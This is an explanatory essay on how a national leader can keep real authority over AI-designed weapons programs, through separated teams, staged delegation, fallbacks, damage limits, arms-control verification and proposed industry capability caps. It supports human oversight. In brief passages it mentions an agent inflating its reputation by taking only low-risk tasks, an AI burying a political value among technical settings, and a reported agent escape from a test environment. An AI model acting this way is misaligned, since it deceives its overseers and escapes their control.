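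## Which arrangements could keep the leader's authority real?

Under today's rules, a ministry could follow every procedure and still give the leader an interceptor program with *V*, the capital's weight, fixed at 40. Several proposals go further by changing who does the work, limiting the harm a bad tool could do, or making it easier for the leader to refuse one.

### Separating the adviser, the designer and the testers

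One AI could advise the leader on what the country needs, a different one could design the program, and officials outside both teams could choose the trials and write the summary. The designers would not see the simulated attacks in advance, so they couldn't tailor the program to them. A single blind spot would then be much less likely to affect the program, the trials and the summary at once. The advising AI would also have no design of its own to defend, so it would be a better source on which of the designer's choices were political.

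Wei and Shu propose a similar arrangement, in which commercial models would only analyse and their output would pass through state-owned layers of software and review. Those layers would control which outputs may inform which actions, send doubtful cases to more senior people, and record the model and version behind each recommendation. Staff could reject a recommendation without stopping the work, and no output could start an attack by itself. The design is conceptual, and Wei and Shu did not test it.

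Separation takes time and gives more people access to secrets. The leader also loses the single coherent proposal that made the AI attractive. If the models make the same mistakes, as models from different companies often do, the country accepts these drawbacks for less protection than it expected. Wei and Shu also mainly aim to protect the state from its suppliers, so a ministry could own every layer of their system and still leave *V* out of the summary.

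### A technical staff of the leader's own

The leader could also have a small technical staff that reports to nobody else, with the right to read any code and order any test. Kistiakowsky briefly had similar power over the American nuclear war plan because of Eisenhower's letter. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that people who delegate a task but lack the expertise to check the result should have a trusted third party, such as a certified human expert or a panel, check it. They write mostly about AI agents delegating to other agents, but the advice also suits a head of government well.

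They also borrow the idea of an *authority gradient* from aviation, where large gaps in rank and experience can stop junior people from speaking up. An engineer who noticed *V* would normally have to convince a manager, the contractor and the ministry before the leader heard about it. With a staff like this, the engineer would need to convince only one person.

The salaries would be trivial compared with the price of an air defence, but the workload would be substantial. If 12 people each work 220 days a year and the government adopts 500 AI designs, each design gets about five days of one person's time. The leader may also come to trust the staff as completely as Churchill trusted Lindemann. Such a staff would be very useful to a leader who meant to misuse the country's weapons, so a legislature has good reason to see the staff's reports too.

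### How far to delegate

The staff can't examine everything, so they need a way to choose what to check. Tomašev and colleagues list many features of a task, and two are especially useful here: how easily someone can verify the result and how far someone can undo the effects. The table applies these to a government.

| | Officials can check the result | Officials can't check it well |
|---|---|---|
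| **The effects are easy to undo** | Fuel deliveries: let the AI plan them, and check a sample | A forecast of the neighbour's intentions: treat it as one opinion and keep revisiting it |
| **The effects are hard to undo** | The rule that divides interceptors between places: demand a proof before using it | A war plan: act first on the parts that the government can still call off |

Tomašev and colleagues would have officials split any task they can't check as a whole into smaller ones, and hand it over only once they can check each piece. They call this "contract-first decomposition". For the missile defence, officials could ask for a proof of the rule that divides the interceptors and for flight trials of the software that recognises decoys. Eventually they would reach *V* and find that no proof or trial can show whether 40 is right. Tomašev and colleagues say that a task whose success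 is a matter of preference typically needs a human to specify the values. So splitting up the work might bring *V* to the leader's attention even if nobody had been looking for it.

This is probably the most promising idea in the framework for a leader in this position. But it works less well if the AI does the splitting and lists *V* among the technical settings. Pieces that each pass their own checks can also fail when combined.

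Officials can also grant authority in stages. At first, the new program might run alongside the old one, unable to launch anything, while officials compare the two. If three interceptors remained, for example, the old program might divide them while the new one would send all three to defend the capital, and officials would ask why. The new program could then control the launchers around one base, with a cap on how many interceptors it could use, and later those across the whole country. For high-stakes work, Tomašev and colleagues propose granting permissions only for the duration of the task and revoking them automatically if monitoring finds suspicious behaviour. If an air-defence program lost its permissions during an attack, another program would need to be ready to take over.

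Staging protects against faults that appear early and in small attacks, but it leaves most of the country without the better program in the meantime. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. A program's reputation can also be inflated by accident if no large attack comes during the trial period. It makes more sense to tie each promotion to harder trials than to months of good performance.

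### Keeping the old program in service

A leader who can't do without a tool isn't really free to refuse it. With three interceptors left, for example, a leader who thinks the capital matters 10 times as much as the border town would still be right to sign for the AI's program, because the expected loss is 1.08 with the program and 11 without one.

Now suppose the country has kept an older program that always sends two interceptors to defend the capital and one to defend the town. It is slower, so each interceptor has only a 75 percent chance of a hit. The expected loss is 10 × 0.25² + 0.25, or 0.875. The leader can refuse the AI's program and be slightly better off. If the ministry knows this, it has a strong reason to offer a program with a *V* the leader would accept.

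Wei and Shu call for this kind of fallback and for the right to return to an earlier version of a model. They argue that a system that stops when its model is unavailable may be safer than one that keeps running, but it leaves the country exposed if nothing can replace it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* also recommends AI that people can separate from the rest of a system, so that they can keep working competently if the AI fails.

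An old program has to be good enough to use, though. If the neighbour builds better decoys and the chance of a hit falls to 50 percent, the expected loss rises to 3, which again makes it hard to refuse the new program. The country therefore has to pay for updates, spare parts and crews who regularly practise without the AI. Someone also has to notice what the new program does to the town, so that the leader knows when to use the old one.

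### Limiting the damage

Some safeguards reduce the harm a flaw causes without helping anyone find it. For example, interceptors could destroy themselves if they strayed into a civilian air corridor, or a cyberweapon could stop working after a week. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* gives the example of a way to disable a missile launched by accident, and stresses that such a safeguard must work independently of the AI. Tomašev and colleagues would let a system automatically reassign a failed task if people can undo the task's effects. If they can't, and the stakes are high, the system should stop the work at once or bring in a human.

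A calculation shows how much such limits can matter. Suppose a tool brings the country a benefit of 30 if it is sound and does 1,000 in harm if it is flawed, and the chance of a flaw is 2 percent. Adopting it unchecked is worth 0.98 × 30 − 0.02 × 1,000, or 9.4 on average. The table compares this with other choices, assuming that each check subtracts 2 from the value and never flags a sound tool, and that the leader rejects any tool a check flags.

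| What the leader does | Average value |
|---|---|
| Adopts the tool unchecked | 9.4 |
| Uses a check that catches 30% of flaws | 13.4 |
| Uses a check that catches 90% of flaws | 25.4 |
| Limits the damage to 100, with no check | 27.4 |
| Limits the damage to 100 and uses the 30% check | 26.0 |
| Limits the damage to 100, but halves the value of a sound tool | 12.7 |

If *p* is the chance of a flaw, *B* the benefit of a sound tool, *c* the share of flaws that the check catches, *D* the damage from a flaw and *k* the cost of the check, the average value is

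(1 − *p*)*B* − *p*(1 − *c*)*D* − *k*

A limit on damage reduces *D*, which matters only when a flaw gets past the check, so the limit is worth more when the check is weaker. Cutting the damage from 1,000 to 100 is worth 18 with no check, 12.6 with the 30 percent check and 1.8 with the 90 percent check. For an AI design that nobody can follow, the available checks may well be closer to 30 percent than to 90. At a price of 2, a check would have to be perfect to do as well as the limit alone.

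The limit also protects a leader who has misjudged the odds. Without it, adopting the tool unchecked does more harm than good once the chance of a flaw exceeds about 3 percent, and the limit raises that threshold to 23 percent. Officials may be unable to tell a 2 percent chance of a flaw from a 5 percent chance, but they can probably tell it from a 25 percent chance.

But limits often make a tool less useful. A program allowed to launch only two interceptors a minute can waste fewer of them, but it will also stop fewer missiles in a large attack. In the example, the limit is better than the 30 percent check only if a sound tool keeps at least 15.7 of its original value of 30. For the limit to be better than the 90 percent check, the tool would have to keep about 28.

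It may also be impossible to limit the damage. Nobody can limit the harm from a war plan once the enemy has responded. Where a limit is possible, it has to address the particular flaw. Self-destructing interceptors would protect airliners but not the border town. A rule that no place may go undefended while two interceptors remain would protect the town, and officials could impose it without knowing about *V*. But the rule would do more harm than good if the leader really did value the capital highly enough.

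### The rival who doesn't wait

The main objection to these arrangements is that a leader who waits will lose to a rival who doesn't. For example, if a country spends a year checking its air defence, a neighbour that already has an AI-designed missile force may attack before the checks are finished.

Sometimes this is correct. In the calculation, the 30 percent check adds 4 to the tool's average value. Suppose the check takes a month, and there is a 1 in 100 chance of an attack that month which would do 500 more damage to the country without the new program. The expected loss from the delay is then 5, so the leader should skip the check. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 200, the expected loss is 2.5 and the check is worthwhile. An older program can also change the decision. If it reduced the extra damage from an attack from 500 to 200, the expected loss would be only 2, even with a 1 in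 100 chance of an attack.

The objection is therefore strongest when an attack is likely soon, the new tool is much better than the old one, and the check is slow and finds little. It is weaker against a limit on damage or a fallback, because neither has to delay the new tool. It also assumes that the rival's tool works. A neighbour that rushes a flawed air defence into service has mostly weakened itself, and the leader would gain nothing by doing the same.

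An unreliable tool can be more dangerous than a slow one, particularly when a mistake could start a war. In November 1979 an American nuclear command computer gave a false alarm because someone had loaded a training tape. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have taken this for a real attack, because a realistic tape contains the same signals as an attack. Someone had to look beyond the sensors to recognize the error. A country that adopted such an AI before its rival would have made this mistake first.

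Non-nuclear systems also pose this danger. The same article describes a hypothetical AI with authority to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also supported the other side's nuclear forces, its leaders might think a nuclear attack was coming. In such a case, both countries have reason to want each other's tools to be reliable, and might do better to slow down together.

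### What rivals would have to verify

An agreement to slow down would have to let each side check whether the other was complying. Nuclear agreements could rely on physical evidence. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles measured the neutrons coming from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from the outside. No comparable instrument can show that an AI system is harmless.

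If the two neighbours agreed that a human must be able to refuse every launch recommended by an AI, inspectors would have to confirm that the program they had examined was the one connected to the launchers, and that nobody replaced it after they left. They would also need evidence that the operator had enough time and authority to refuse. Satellite photographs can show a missile silo, but they can't show any of this. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* concludes that limits on military AI would be impossible to verify even with inspections, because a determined country could disguise what its code was for.

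That may be too pessimistic about some kinds of agreement. Training the largest models takes many chips and a lot of electricity, which are easier to monitor than code. But a limit on training wouldn't show which program was running in an interceptor battery. Fujimoto and Benz also discuss confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without setting limits. The neighbours could tell each other how they test their warning systems, for instance, or invite observers to an exercise. Either could still cheat, but both would be less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. This goal is modest, but even traditional arms control is struggling. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

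### Limits on how capable AI becomes

AI companies compete with one another much as countries do. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that these companies agree on common limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* treats competition as a source of progress and a protection against concentrated power, but argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. If the proposal worked, it would keep the gap between AIs that design tools and the people who review those tools from growing faster than people could manage.

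OpenAI suggests measuring capability by *perplexity*, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a lower score is better. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But the proposal doesn't say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of "saying there are no limits".

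Perplexity has attracted more technical criticism. It describes a model after its initial training on text, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures and welcomed shared measures. He called the underlying measure an excellent research tool, but argued that using it as the basis for a limit has drawbacks that any complete system for pacing AI would need to address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

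A common objection to capping perplexity is that models can keep improving through later training while their perplexity stays the same. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied models that anyone can download and found that those with the same perplexity still improved about 52 percent as fast as the best such models did overall (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). If the leading companies' private models behave similarly, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, which would still be a large effect for one rule.

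Some companies have accepted delays despite competition. OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. But a lasting limit might require far more than a few weeks' delay.

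Outsiders could check some of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. This would partly fill the gap that Constantin found in OpenAI's proposal, at least for companies that let the evaluators in.

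But a limit on superintelligence may come too late to help the leader with the interceptor program. A fairly ordinary programmer could set *V* at 40 without telling anyone, and so could a model well below any threshold the companies are likely to choose.

### The Manchester Compact

On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails. AI should do "what we want", and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should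 be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first guardrail is the most relevant to the leader's problem and the hardest to meet. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter that the AI Security Institute's directors sent to Burnham the day before the speech, warning that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. Being able to notice a failure and step in is a more realistic goal. The institute will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting.

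Like the American definitions of steerable and controllable AI, the guardrail does not specify who must be able to step in. A standard would be more useful to a leader if it specified both that person and which choices must be referred to an elected politician.

Most of the published criticism concerns Britain's failure to pass a law of its own, and much of it predates the speech. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham in September to support a ban on superintelligence, but the government declined. In *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, Breese (2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain had effectively banned it already because of its copyright law and its lack of the necessary energy and data centres. Narayan didn't want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Open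 Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) criticises the government's "continued failure" to regulate AI in a way that protects human rights.

These critics also have a point about the compact. Burnham has asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the AI Security Institute's help with independent evaluations, but a company can decline both until a country turns the guardrails into law.
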